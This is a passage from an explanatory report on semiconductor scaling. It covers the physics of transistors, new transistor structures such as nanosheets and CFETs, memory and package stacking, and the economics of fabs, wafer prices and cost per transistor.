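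A thinner channel helps because it keeps every electron close to the gate. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, estimate that once gates are shorter than about 10 nm, the channel must be well under 5 nm thick to keep the swing below about 70 mV. Five nanometres is only about nine repeats of the silicon crystal, so one extra atomic step on the surface noticeably changes the transistor, and the charge carriers keep scattering off both faces.

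Short gates also let electrons pass through the barrier by quantum tunnelling. The chance of tunnelling falls exponentially with the barrier's width, roughly as exp(−2L√(2mE)/ħ), where L is the width, E the height, m the electron's effective mass in the material and ħ the reduced Planck constant. With a barrier of 0.3 electronvolts and an effective mass one fifth of a free electron's, which is about right for silicon, about one electron in 100,000 has enough energy to go over the barrier at room temperature. About one in 80 billion would tunnel through 10 nm, which is negligible. At 5 nm it is one in 300,000, and at 4 nm it is one in 23,000, so most of the leakage then goes through the barrier. Real barriers have rounded tops and are thinner near the peak, so tunnelling matters at greater widths than this estimate suggests. Wong and colleagues describe silicon's leakage as rising sharply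 below 10 nm.

imec's forecasts for the gate pitch reflect all this. According to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, imec puts the pitch at about 48 nm for today's 2 nm generation, 45 nm for A14 in 2028 and 42 nm for A10 around 2030. It then expects no change until A3 in 2038, at 39 nm. One generation of Dennard scaling would have taken 48 nm down to 34. Actual processes differ a little from imec's figures. Intel's 18A has a gate pitch of 50 nm, while TSMC's N3 already has 45 nm, after a cut of 6 nm from N5 that James describes in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*.

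### Gates on more sides of the channel

For decades the channel lay flat in the surface of the wafer with the gate on top. From around the 14 nm node, most chipmakers switched to the FinFET, in which the channel is a thin upright fin of silicon. The gate covers both sides and the top of the fin, so every point in the fin is close to the gate. The fin also saves chip area, because current flows along all the covered surfaces. A fin 50 nm tall and 6 nm thick gives the current 106 nm of width (two sides and a top) in a strip 6 nm wide, although the gaps needed between fins take up some of the area saved.

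Designers can only use whole fins, however. Cells with fewer fins take up less room but deliver less current. imec's *Logic CMOS scaling* describes the most advanced FinFET cells as having two fins, which leaves little to remove. Designers who need some three-fin cells to reach their target speed on TSMC's N3P can switch to N3X, a faster and somewhat leakier version, use two-fin cells throughout and save 9 per cent of the area. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains that electrical interference between fins also keeps them from getting much taller or closer together.

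The nanosheet transistor, also called gate-all-around, lays the channel flat again but splits it into several stacked sheets. The fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etches them into a narrow stack and later dissolves the silicon-germanium. This leaves thin silicon sheets suspended between source and drain. The fab then fills the space around them with the gate, which covers all four sides of each sheet. Designers can also vary the sheets' width, choosing wide ones for speed and narrow ones for low power.

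TSMC began volume production of nanosheet transistors with N2 in the last quarter of 2025. Compared with N3E, an improved version of N3, N2 runs 10 to 15 per cent faster at the same power or uses 25 to 30 per cent less power at the same speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*. Logic density rose by at most 20 per cent. The new shape therefore improved speed and power more than density, and further gains in density have to come largely from the layout of the cells.

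### Lower cells

Designers assemble logic circuits from standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform a simple function. All the cells in a set have the same height so that they line up in rows, and more complicated functions need wider cells. A cell's width is a multiple of the gate pitch. Engineers count height in tracks, the lanes for the horizontal wires that run across the cell, so a cell's height is the number of tracks times the distance between wires. They usually measure how tightly a process packs logic by multiplying gate pitch by cell height.

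A two-input NAND gate has four transistors and is typically three gate pitches wide. With imec's figures for N2, a gate pitch of 48 nm and six tracks 22 nm apart, the cell is 132 nm tall and covers about 0.019 µm². On imec's A7 node, with a gate pitch of 42 nm and a height of 80 nm, it would cover about 0.010 µm². Much of the saving comes in the last step, from A10 to A7, which cuts the number of tracks from 5.5 to 4.5 without moving the transistor gates or wires closer together. That cut alone raises density by 22 per cent.

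| imec node | Expected year | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Tracks | Pitch × height (nm²) | Density gain over previous node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | in production | 48 | 132 | 6 | 6,336 | |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5.5 | 5,175 | 1.22 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 5.5 | 4,116 | 1.26 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 4.5 | 3,360 | 1.22 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 4 | 2,688 | 1.25 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3 | 1,950 | 1.38 |

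The footprint shrinks by a factor of 3.2 from N2 to A3. Halving the number of tracks contributes a factor of 2, closer wires about 1.3 and closer gates about 1.2. Printing finer features therefore accounts for less than half of the gain, even on the roadmap of an institute that expects scaling to continue. The roadmap also implies a slower pace than Moore's law, since a factor of 3.2 over the 13 years from 2025 is a 9 to 10 per cent increase in density a year, or a doubling every seven to eight years.

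A track can be removed from a cell only if whatever occupies it is removed too, and power lines are one candidate. In an ordinary chip, power enters at the top and passes down through 15 or more layers of wiring, losing some voltage on the way. Each cell has a supply line along one edge and a ground line along the other, both wide to keep their resistance low. If each line were two tracks wide and shared with the neighbouring row, together they would take up two of each cell's six tracks.

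Backside power delivery moves the power lines to the back of the wafer. The fab first builds the transistors and signal wiring, then bonds the wafer face down to a second wafer for support. It removes almost all the silicon from the back and connects power to the transistors from there. Intel's 18A process already does this. TSMC's A16, an N2P process with backside power, was ready for production in 2026, and the first chips should appear about a year later, according to ITHome's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图*. TSMC claims that A16 raises chip density by 7 to 10 per cent, much less than removing two of six tracks would give.

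Backside power also takes extra design work, which is worthwhile mainly in large, power-hungry chips. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects some AI accelerators to use it, while phone chips such as the iPhone's do not (reported in UDN's *台積魏哲家：A14客戶參與比2奈米更活躍*). TSMC's A14 will therefore keep its power lines on the front, and its A12 variant will add backside power in 2029.

The gap between the n-type and p-type transistors in a CMOS cell also adds to the cell's height. N-type transistors conduct with electrons, and p-type ones with "holes", the places where electrons are missing. The two types need different gate materials, and the fab needs room to work on one without damaging the other. In 2017 imec proposed the forksheet, which puts a thin insulating wall in the gap so that the two types can be much closer together. But the wall had to be only 8 to 10 nm thick, and because the fab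 made it early in the process, every later etching step wore it down. It also obstructed the gate that n-type and p-type transistors share in 90 per cent of real cases.

imec gave up that design and moved the wall to the edge of the cell, where it separates transistors of the same type and can be 15 nm thick. The fab also makes it near the end of the process. imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap* reports from simulations that this version reaches a cell height of 90 nm at A10, against 115 nm for A14 nanosheets. The simulations also suggest that A10 needs the new design just to match the speed of A14 and N2, so the gain would be in density and not in speed. By 2026 imec's roadmap had 98 nm for A10 instead of 90.

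### Transistors on top of transistors

A CFET, or complementary field-effect transistor, eliminates the gap by stacking the n-type transistor on top of the p-type one, so the pair takes up little more area than one of them did. Intel has reported that logic circuits shrank by 30 to 50 per cent in its experiments, making them 1.4 to 2 times as dense. imec expects CFETs to be 1.6 to 1.8 times as dense as nanosheets, according to Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034*. That is much more than the 1.22-fold gain in the table for A7, the node at which imec thinks CFETs could enter production. imec leaves open, though, whether chipmakers will use CFETs there or develop nanosheets further.

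The fab can build both transistors from one tall stack of layers in a single sequence of steps, which requires etching and filling very deep, narrow structures. Or it can pattern the two separately, which makes the steps simpler but means doing some of them twice. The separate approach also requires flipping the wafer two times, which distorts it and makes it hard to line up connections from front to back. imec considers the single sequence the faster route to production.

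The lower transistor is harder to connect than the upper one, and contacts from the back of the wafer help. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* (September 2026) reports that a new way of making those contacts raised the share of lower transistors that survived the process from 45 to 85 per cent and increased their current fivefold. Even at 85 per cent, a circuit with 20 such transistors would work only about 4 per cent of the time if failures were independent, and a processor has billions. TSMC has gone further and demonstrated a ring oscillator, a loop of simple switching circuits used for testing, with around 1,000 transistors, according to TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026).

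Other companies are also working on stacked transistors. In June 2026 IBM presented a design it calls Nanostack and labels 0.7 nm, and claimed that it would allow at least another decade of scaling (Chen, 2026, *IBM breaks sub-1nm barrier with 3D nanostack transistor platform*). A few days later, Samsung showed research on its own three-dimensional transistor (Chen, 2026, *Samsung showcases 3D stacked transistor breakthrough for next-gen chips*). None of these companies is selling a processor with stacked transistors.

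Beyond CFETs, imec hopes to replace the silicon itself with two-dimensional materials such as molybdenum disulphide, whose crystals form sheets only three atoms thick. These sheets provide the very thin channel that a short gate needs. Their electrons also have a higher effective mass, and a larger energy gap separates the conducting states from the rest, so fewer electrons tunnel through. The problems are mostly in manufacturing. Wong and colleagues list growth temperatures that can exceed 800 °C, damage from transferring films between wafers, poor p-type transistors, high contact resistance at low voltage, and no reliable way to add impurities. In TSMC's 2025 experiments, the subthreshold swing was still above 100 mV.

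In June 2026 imec, ASML and TSMC reported that they had made both n-type and p-type transistors from two-dimensional materials on a standard 300 mm wafer, and that 94 per cent worked (James (2026), *Post-silicon era gets closer*). The transistors had 28 nm gates at a 50 nm pitch, no closer together than silicon transistors in production today. The result is evidence that ordinary fab equipment can handle the materials, which had been in doubt, but it provides little evidence yet about density. imec's longer research roadmap lists their first use in 2043. Its dates mark the end of development and do not always match those on imec's other roadmap. For example, CFETs appear in 2034 on one and 2033 on the other.

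### Stacking memory, chips and packages

For years, manufacturers have made flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, denser by stacking memory cells. The fab deposits hundreds of alternating conducting and insulating layers, etches narrow holes down through them, and lines each hole with a charge-trapping film and a silicon channel. A memory cell forms wherever a hole crosses a conducting layer. One round of printing and etching holes therefore makes cells on every conducting layer, and the cells don't have to get smaller.

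SK hynix's newest flash chips have 321 layers, up from 238, and hold 44 per cent more data per wafer. The process has 30 per cent more steps, so if cost rose in proportion, each bit would cost about 10 per cent less (1.30/1.44 = 0.90). But the company can't etch a good hole through more than about 120 layers at once, because the hole is already about a hundred times as deep as it is wide. It therefore builds the chip as three stacks and repeats the hole-making for each. Wong and colleagues note that Micron gets about the same density from 276 layers in two stacks, which should cost substantially less.

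Flash makers also store more bits in each cell by distinguishing more levels of charge. Five bits need 32 levels, which are very hard to tell apart. SK hynix has built experimental cells that are split in two. Each half needs only six levels, and together they give 36 combinations. Wong and colleagues doubt that this is cost-effective yet.

Manufacturers have not been able to stack logic transistors the way they stack flash memory cells. Flash cells are slow, identical and wired together in long chains, and their channels work in silicon that is far from a perfect crystal. A processor's transistors need high-quality silicon and their own contacts, in patterns that vary across the chip. Building another layer of them means repeating most of the expensive steps.

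With DRAM, manufacturers usually stack finished chips. High-bandwidth memory, the kind used in AI accelerators, is a stack of thinned DRAM chips with vertical connections running through them. The stack sits right beside the processor and exchanges data with it over thousands of short wires. Stacking fits more bits into each square millimetre of the package, but it does not lower the cost per bit, because each chip still needs its own piece of wafer and the connections and assembly add to the cost.

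Processor makers do the same with logic. TSMC bonds one chip directly onto another. It plans to offer this for two A14 chips in 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per unit of area as two stacked N2 chips have now. It also places chips side by side on a common base that carries the wiring between them. Chips meant to work together like this are called chiplets. TSMC is producing packages of about 4,700 mm², 5.5 times the area of one full lithography exposure, and plans packages of about 12,000 mm², or 14 exposures, for 2028 (TSMC, 2026). The larger package would hold around 10 big processor chips and 20 memory stacks.

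Such a package contains about two and a half times as many transistors as today's. It also uses about two and a half times as much wafer, so each transistor is no smaller or cheaper than before. Chiplets do save money by raising yield. If defects are scattered at random, with an average of one per 1,000 mm², 45 per cent of 800 mm² chips have no defects, compared with 82 per cent of 200 mm² chips. Making four small chips instead of one large one, and testing them before assembly, therefore gives about 1.8 times as much working silicon per wafer, less the area used for connections. But this saving comes only once, when the chip is divided, and does not grow with each generation.

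Designers can also make each chiplet on the process that suits it, reserving the newest node for circuits that benefit from it. imec wants to extend this idea to a single chip with stacked layers for logic, memory and power management. Heat is an obstacle because it has to escape from the lower layers through the ones above.

TSMC projects that packaging and stacking will multiply computing capacity per package by 87, and the bandwidth of its memory by 34, within five years, according to Hardwareluxx's *TSMC Europe OIP 2026* (2026). TSMC promises that energy efficiency will improve by a factor of 2.3 from N3P to A12, a process planned for 2029. The remaining factor of almost 40 in computing capacity must come from more silicon, more power and better design, so customers will also pay for far more wafers.

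### How fast density has risen

TSMC publishes a claimed gain in logic density for most of its nodes, so the pace can be followed over more than a decade. TSMC's description of N5 gives no figure, but one can be estimated from a worked example in WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022). The logic on the example chip takes up about 210 mm² on N16 and 43 mm² on N5, a factor of 4.8. TSMC claims a factor of 3 for N16 to N7, which leaves about 1.6 for N7 to N5. The yearly rates below assume that N16 entered production in 2015.

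| Node | Gain in logic density | Volume production | Yearly rate | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | up to 3 over N16 | 2018 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| N5 | about 1.6 over N7 (estimate) | 2020 | 26% | 2.9 years |
| N3E | 1.6 over N5 | 2023 | 17% | 4.4 years |
| N2 | up to 1.2 over N3E | 2025 | 10% | 7.6 years |
| A14 | about 1.2 over N2 | 2028 (planned) | 6% | 11 years |
| A13 | 1.06 over A14 | 2029 (planned) | 6% | 11 years |

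Moore's law, a doubling of density every two years, requires growth of 41 per cent a year. TSMC's logic density was still growing that fast when N7 arrived in 2018. Since then growth has slowed with each new process, except that A13 is planned to continue at about the same rate as A14. From 2020 to 2025 logic density rose by a factor of 1.9, whereas Moore's law would have given 5.7. If TSMC meets its plans, density will rise by a factor of about 2.5 in the nine years from N5 to A13, compared with 23 under Moore's law.

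The gains have become smaller and the gaps between nodes longer. Chipmakers now introduce a new generation about every three years and release small improvements in between. One of these is A13, for which TSMC optically shrinks the A14 pattern to 97 per cent of its size in each direction, saving 6 per cent in area. Another is N2U, an improved 2 nm process due in 2028, which adds 2 to 3 per cent to the logic density of N2P.

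TSMC's figures for A14's density gain vary. TSMC (2025) promised more than 20 per cent over N2. In July 2026 the company said nearly 20, according to TrendForce's *TSMC A14 Validation Nears 90% of Target* (2026). At a workshop in Munich later that year it gave 23 per cent over N2P, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026), and another slide showed 25. Even 25 per cent over three years is less than 8 per cent a year.

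Outside estimates suggest somewhat faster recent progress. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* cites an estimate by the analysis firm TechInsights of about 313 million transistors per square millimetre for N2, and WikiChip Fuse's example implies 138 million for N5. That is a 2.3-fold increase in five years, or a doubling roughly every four years. The comparison is rough because the two analysts may have assumed different mixes of cells. TechInsights also estimates 238 million for Intel's 18A and 231 million for Samsung's 2 nm process, but figures for different manufacturers are only partly comparable for the same reason.

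### Memory cells that stopped shrinking

These numbers describe logic, but a processor also needs memory on the chip, usually SRAM, which stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. TSMC's smallest SRAM cell measured 0.021 µm² on N5. It shrank by 5 per cent to 0.0199 µm² on N3, then went back to 0.021 µm² on N3E. The N2 cell is still 0.021 µm², according to Lapedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, and IEEE Spectrum (2025) gives the same size for Intel's 18A. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A* listed 0.0175 µm² for N2, but TSMC presented the larger figure at a circuit conference in February 2025.

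SRAM cells were already simple, with transistors close to the minimum size, so they had few spare fins or tracks to remove when logic cells lost theirs. Small random differences between the transistors in a cell can also make it lose its bit, and these differences matter more as transistors get smaller.

TSMC has nevertheless fitted more SRAM into the same area by shrinking the surrounding circuits that read and write the cells. Cells of 0.021 µm² packed with nothing between them would hold 47.6 million bits per square millimetre. N2 achieves 38.1 million, or 80 per cent of that. *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*, from Hardwareluxx, reports that SRAM density rose by 6 per cent from N5 to N3E and by 11 per cent from N3E to N2. That is about 18 per cent in five years, while logic density nearly doubled.

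Because the memory hardly shrinks, it takes up a larger share of each new generation of chips. In WikiChip Fuse's example of a chip with 10 billion transistors, 40 per cent of them in SRAM, the SRAM covers 17.6 per cent of the chip on N16, 22.5 per cent on N5 and nearly 30 per cent on N3. It also limits how much denser the whole chip becomes. TSMC quotes "chip density" for a mixture of 50 per cent logic, 30 per cent SRAM and 20 per cent analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals and barely shrink. If those are shares of area and the analog part did not shrink at all, the 60 per cent gain in logic density from N5 to N3E would have made the whole chip only about 26 per cent denser.

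For A14, TSMC plans 28 per cent more SRAM density than N2, or about 48 million bits per square millimetre. Cells of 0.021 µm² could not reach that density even with no space between them, so this time the cell itself has to shrink. It would have to measure about 0.017 µm² if the surrounding circuits took up the same share of the area as on N2. TSMC's plans for A14 also include SRAM stacked on the processor from 2029.

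## The view that cost ends the shrink before physics does

TSMC and imec have planned denser processes into the 2030s, but a chipmaker will build them only if enough customers pay for the result. Some engineers and economists therefore expect shrinking to stop before it reaches physical limits. Their argument starts from Moore's 1965 paper, which was about the cheapest way to make a component. While smaller transistors were also cheaper, nearly every product gained by moving to the new node, and the extra sales paid for the next one. If a smaller transistor costs the same as the old one, only customers who need more speed, less power or more transistors on one chip have a reason to move. Fewer customers then have to cover the rising cost of each new node.

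Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, describe a cycle that used to speed up progress and now slows it down. When processors improve less, people replace their computers later. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that PC owners were waiting five or six years to replace their machines instead of four, and the time American smartphone owners waited to replace their phones rose from 23 months in 2014 to 31 months in 2018. Later replacement means fewer sales and less money to develop the next node, so processors improve even less.

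### Rock's law and the cost of a fab

Rock's law, named after the early Intel investor Arthur Rock, is the observation that the cost of a leading fab doubles about every four years, or grows 19 per cent a year. Thompson and Spanuth found slower growth of 11 per cent a year over 25 years, which doubles the cost in just over six and a half years. Including the cost of developing the process, growth was 13 per cent a year from 2001 to 2014.

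At either rate, the cost of a fab has risen enormously since the 1970s. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, estimated in 2017 that a next-generation fab cost about $7 billion to build and equip. Working back at 11 per cent a year gives about $500 million in 1992 and $90 million in 1975. At Rock's rate the 1975 fab would have cost only $5 million, so the early figure depends heavily on which rate held in those years. TSMC planned to spend $19.5 billion on its first N3 plant, due in 2022, and TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) puts the cost of a 2 nm fab at $25 billion to $35 billion.

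Part of the recent increase in fab costs comes from building bigger fabs. In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, Bajarin (2026) compares fabs of equal capacity. He estimates that the equipment and buildings to process 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at N5 and $28 billion to $30 billion at N2 and A16. Over the five years from N5 to N2, that cost rose 12 to 13 per cent a year, close to Thompson and Spanuth's rate and well below Rock's.

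Most of the money goes on machines. Thompson and Spanuth attribute the long rise in cost overwhelmingly to lithography, where each generation of scanner has cost about twice as much as the last. Bajarin points to a newer cause, which is that nanosheet transistors and backside power make much of a chipmaker's installed equipment obsolete. At the last major transition, a chipmaker could reuse 60 to 70 per cent of its equipment.

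TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on fabs and equipment in 2026, a budget it left unchanged in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). At the start of the year it had planned $52 billion to $56 billion. Its 2019 budget was $14 billion to $15 billion (TSMC, 2019). The 2026 budget is more than the roughly $55.5 billion that TSMC and Samsung together spent in 2021, by the count in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC and Samsung Foundry Becoming Dominant Makers of Advanced Chips*. Forecasts for 2027 average $75 billion and go as high as $90 billion, according to Wallstreetcn's report on TSMC's October earnings call. TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way.

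### What a wafer has to pay back

TSMC writes off its equipment evenly over five years and its buildings over ten, according to *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* by Jones (2020), who runs a firm that sells cost models to chip companies and their suppliers. A fab running at its full capacity of 50,000 wafers a month makes three million wafers in five years. If equipment accounts for the whole investment, Bajarin's estimates imply a capital cost of about $5,300 for each N5 wafer and $9,700 for each N2 wafer. The true figures are somewhat lower because buildings take longer to write off.

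The remaining cost of a wafer covers the blank silicon, wages, maintenance, electricity, water and hundreds of consumable materials. Jones finds that the total cost drops by more than half once the company has written off the equipment, so depreciation must make up more than half the cost of a wafer on a new node. The fab also costs nearly the same to run whether it is busy or idle. At half capacity, the capital cost would be about $19,300 per N2 wafer. A company without enough customers to fill a new fab therefore cannot match the prices of a company that has enough.

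That helps to explain why so few companies still make leading-edge processors. Thompson and Spanuth count 25 manufacturers with a leading-edge fab in 2002 and 2003. WikiChip's *130 nm lithography process*, which covers the main process of that time, lists Fujitsu, Motorola, NEC, Texas Instruments and AMD, among others. All five have since stopped making leading-edge chips. By 2014 to 2016 four manufacturers were left: Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries. GlobalFoundries then gave up on the next node, leaving three. Bits&Chips' *The wars at the leading edge have begun* cites an estimate that TSMC makes 92 per cent of the leading-edge chips that foundries produce for other companies.

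Thompson and Spanuth explain how the remaining manufacturers paid for their fabs. Fixed costs were growing by 13 per cent a year and the chip market by only 5 per cent. But if 25 companies with equal shares become four, the average share rises from 4 to 25 per cent, or 14 per cent a year over the period. Together with market growth, that more than covers the rising costs. Companies can gain share this way only while there are competitors left to drop out. On the trends Thompson and Spanuth measured, the market would have room for only one leading-edge manufacturer by some point between 2026 and 2032, and one new fab per node would cost as much as the industry's yearly revenue. They did not expect this to happen, and concluded that manufacturers would have to release new nodes much more slowly.

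Nodes have come more slowly since, but the market's growth did not stay at 5 per cent a year. TSMC expected revenue of about $10 billion in the last quarter of 2019 and expects $52 billion to $54 billion in the last quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. On those forecasts, its quarterly revenue will have grown about fivefold, while its capital budget has grown a little more than fourfold. The squeeze that Thompson and Spanuth describe is real for companies with few outside customers, but TSMC has so far escaped it. They found that Intel's fixed costs rose from 60 per cent to over 100 per cent of its variable costs in a decade.

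### Why transistors used to get cheaper

Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, explains the long decline by splitting the cost of a transistor into the area it takes up and the cost of processing each unit of silicon area. The area halved with each node. Each new node raised the processing cost per unit of area, but periodic moves to larger wafers brought it back down. Over long periods the cost per unit of area was nearly constant, so the cost of a transistor halved with each node. This was a fall of 21 per cent a year when a new node came every three years, and almost 30 per cent once nodes began to arrive every two years in the mid-1990s.

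Wafers last changed size around 2002, when the industry moved to a diameter of 300 mm at the 130 nm node. The industry expected 450 mm wafers at 22 nm, but Intel adopted that node in 2012 without them, and no manufacturer has introduced them since. According to Intel's published figures, the area saving from 130 nm to 22 nm was also below the ideal, averaging 38 per cent per node. With that saving, a wafer can still become 61 per cent more expensive (1/0.62 = 1.61) before the cost of a transistor rises.

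Foundry prices followed the old pattern of falling cost per transistor down to 28 nm. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* lists unofficial prices of $2,000 for a 90 nm wafer and $3,000 for a 28 nm one. If density doubled in each of the three steps between them, a 28 nm transistor cost about a fifth as much as a 90 nm one.

### The case that the decline stopped at 28 nm

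Zvi Or-Bach, who runs the 3D-chip company MonolithIC 3D, argued in *Moore's Law Has Stopped at 28nm!* (2014) that chipmakers could keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip, but no longer at a lower cost. The best-known support for this came from Milind Shah of Google in a 2023 short course at IEDM, the main conference on transistor research. According to Or-Bach, Shah found that each generation used to cut the cost of a transistor by 30%, but that the cost has stayed level since 28 nm. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that Shah measured the cost of 100 million gates, which has been flat or higher since TSMC began mass production at 28 nm.

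If the cost of a transistor had kept falling by the old factor through the six generations from 20 nm to 3 nm, it would now be about 12 per cent of what it was at 28 nm. According to Shah, it is the same as it was then. Or-Bach has an interest in the conclusion because his company promotes stacking as the alternative to shrinking. Shah's employer buys chips in large numbers and has less reason to exaggerate, though a buyer sees prices and not the manufacturer's costs.

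Earlier evidence for the claim was weaker than it looked. *Moore's Law at 50* (McLellan, 2016) reports that Greg Yeric, a researcher at the processor designer ARM, told the same conference in 2015 that the graphs showing costs rising after 28 nm all came from one model by the consultancy IBS. Foundries publish no price lists, so outsiders had few other sources. Yeric also noted that people who predicted the end of Moore's law had often relied on early data from a new process and underestimated how much it would improve as production volume grew. In slides from a 2016 talk, he concluded that cost per transistor was still falling, but that this answer needed a caveat.

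Jones, the cost modeller, went further in a conference talk he wrote up for SemiWiki. He modelled a new Taiwanese fab processing 40,000 wafers a month and found that the fall in costs paused only once, from 20 nm to 16 nm, because the foundries introduced FinFETs there without shrinking anything. Costs then fell at the historical rate in his model, and he noted that Intel's published trend matched his exactly as far as 7 nm. But much of his curve was a forecast, because neither 7 nm nor anything beyond it was in production yet.

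The first estimates for real 5 nm wafers were much less favourable. In 2020, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, put the price of a 7 nm wafer at $9,346 and a 5 nm wafer at $16,988. In CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs 17000*, a large chip costs $233 at 7 nm and $238 at 5 nm, so the higher wafer price cancelled the entire gain in density. Jones considers the institute's 5 nm price too high because it applied one depreciation rate and one profit margin to every node. A lower wafer price would have made the 5 nm chip somewhat cheaper, but nowhere near half the cost of the 7 nm chip.

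### From N3 to N2

The gain in density from N3 to N2 is too small to offset the higher price of a wafer. EE Times' *TSMC Price Hikes End the Era of Cheap Transistors* (2025) gives about $20,000 for an N3 wafer and $30,000 or more for N2. A chip that mixes logic, memory and analog circuits becomes only about 15 per cent denser, so at $30,000 a wafer, each transistor costs about 30 per cent more (1.50/1.15 = 1.30). With the same gain in density, a 20 per cent rise in the wafer price would make a transistor about 4 per cent more expensive, while a 10 per cent rise would make it about 4 per cent cheaper.

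These wafer prices come from press reports, and TSMC does not comment on them. Prices also vary by customer, and Apple, the largest, probably pays less than others. PhoneArena describes a later report that N2 would cost only 10 to 20 per cent more than N3. The same article mentions another report that N3 wafers had already reached $25,000 to $27,000, which would make $30,000 for N2 an increase of 11 to 20 per cent. The reports of a 50 per cent rise and a 20 per cent rise could then both be right, because the first uses N3's old price and the second its current one. In that case, the N3 transistor became at least 25 per cent more expensive after its introduction, with no change in its size.

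TechInsights has modelled TSMC's N5, N3 and N2 prices, starting with the equipment, but the public summary, *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026), gives no figures and reports only that TSMC now raises prices every year. As a rough substitute, the table combines the prices listed by Tom's Hardware with the density gains TSMC claims. The last column assumes that a mixed chip became 26 per cent denser from N5 to N3 and 15 per cent denser from N3 to N2. For A16, both columns use TSMC's claim of 7 to 10 per cent.

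| Node | Production | Unofficial wafer price | Price per logic transistor (N5 = 1) | Price per transistor, mixed chip (N5 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2020 | $16,000 | 1 | 1 |
| N3 | 2022 | $18,000–20,000 | 0.7–0.8 | 0.9–1.0 |
| N2 | 2025 | $30,000 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| A16 | 2026 | $45,000 | 1.3–1.4 | 1.8 |

On these figures, N3 still made transistors cheaper, at least in logic, but N2 erased that gain. The A16 price is the least reliable, because the Taiwanese newspaper that reported it referred only to "more advanced" nodes. Bajarin's model gives a similar slope. In it, a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 at N5 and about $11 at A16, the middle of a range from the high single digits to the low teens. He too had to piece his inputs together, and he says he is more confident in the direction than in the level.

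### Whether the price reflects the cost

A foundry with little competition can raise its prices even when its costs have not changed, so rising prices alone do not prove that shrinking has become uneconomic. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 47.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2018 (TSMC, 2018) to 66.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Its customers therefore went from paying 1.9 times the production cost to paying about three times, which would raise prices by more than half even if production costs had stayed the same.

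The newest wafers contribute less to that profit than the average suggests. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, N2 rose from 3 to 8 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue, while the company's gross margin fell by 1.3 percentage points. TSMC attributed the fall mainly to N2. If the shift towards N2 explains the whole fall, N2's margin is roughly 42 per cent, about 26 points below that of the other processes. A wafer priced at $30,000 would then cost about $17,000 to make. The $9,700 of capital cost estimated above is 56 per cent of that, which agrees with Jones's finding that depreciation makes up more than half.

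If depreciation made up the same share of the cost at N5, a wafer cost about $9,500 to make when that process was new, and an N2 wafer costs about 1.8 times as much. Logic became 1.9 times denser from N5 to N2, so a logic transistor costs roughly 6 per cent less to make. A mixed chip became only 1.45 times denser, so its average transistor costs about 25 per cent more. These are rough estimates, but even large errors would not change the conclusion that the decline has nearly stopped, because at the old rate the cost would have fallen by at least two thirds in five years. Higher margins explain some of what customers pay, but not why the production cost per transistor stopped falling.

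Transistors can also become cheaper without a new node. Once a fab has written off its machines, its wafers cost less than half as much to make as before. Soft Machines' *Economics after Moore's Law* therefore expects the cost of chips from older fabs to fall steeply as the leading edge slows down. But Jones observes that foundries usually keep much of this saving, which is why their margins are higher on old processes than on new ones. PhoneArena reports that TSMC's 3 nm to 7 nm fabs were running at full capacity and that TSMC was raising prices for those processes by single-digit percentages. Customers will probably see the saving only when TSMC has spare capacity or faces serious competition.

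### The cost of designing a chip

A customer must also pay to design the chip, and this cost is the same however many it sells. Tom's Hardware doubts a projection, again from the Taiwanese press, of $725 million for a single 2 nm chip. The figure probably covers a whole family of products. Apple had nine chips on TSMC's N3 processes at the time, from phone processors to the largest Mac processors, and an even split of $725 million would be about $80 million each. Thompson and Spanuth give about the same amount for one specialised chip on the leading-edge process of 2018, compared with $30 million on an older process.

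Buyers care about the design cost per chip sold, which depends on volume. For products that sell in small numbers, shrinking stopped making economic sense years ago. eeNews Europe's *AI report compares 5nm and earlier node wafer costs* (2020) breaks down the 2020 estimate for 5 nm, in which a chip cost its designer $426, made up of $238 for manufacturing, $108 for design and $80 for packaging and testing. Spreading a $725 million design cost over 100 million chips adds about $7 to each, while spreading it over 300,000 adds about $2,400. In Yeric's graphs, the cost of a transistor kept falling at a volume of 100 million chips but was much flatter at 300,000.

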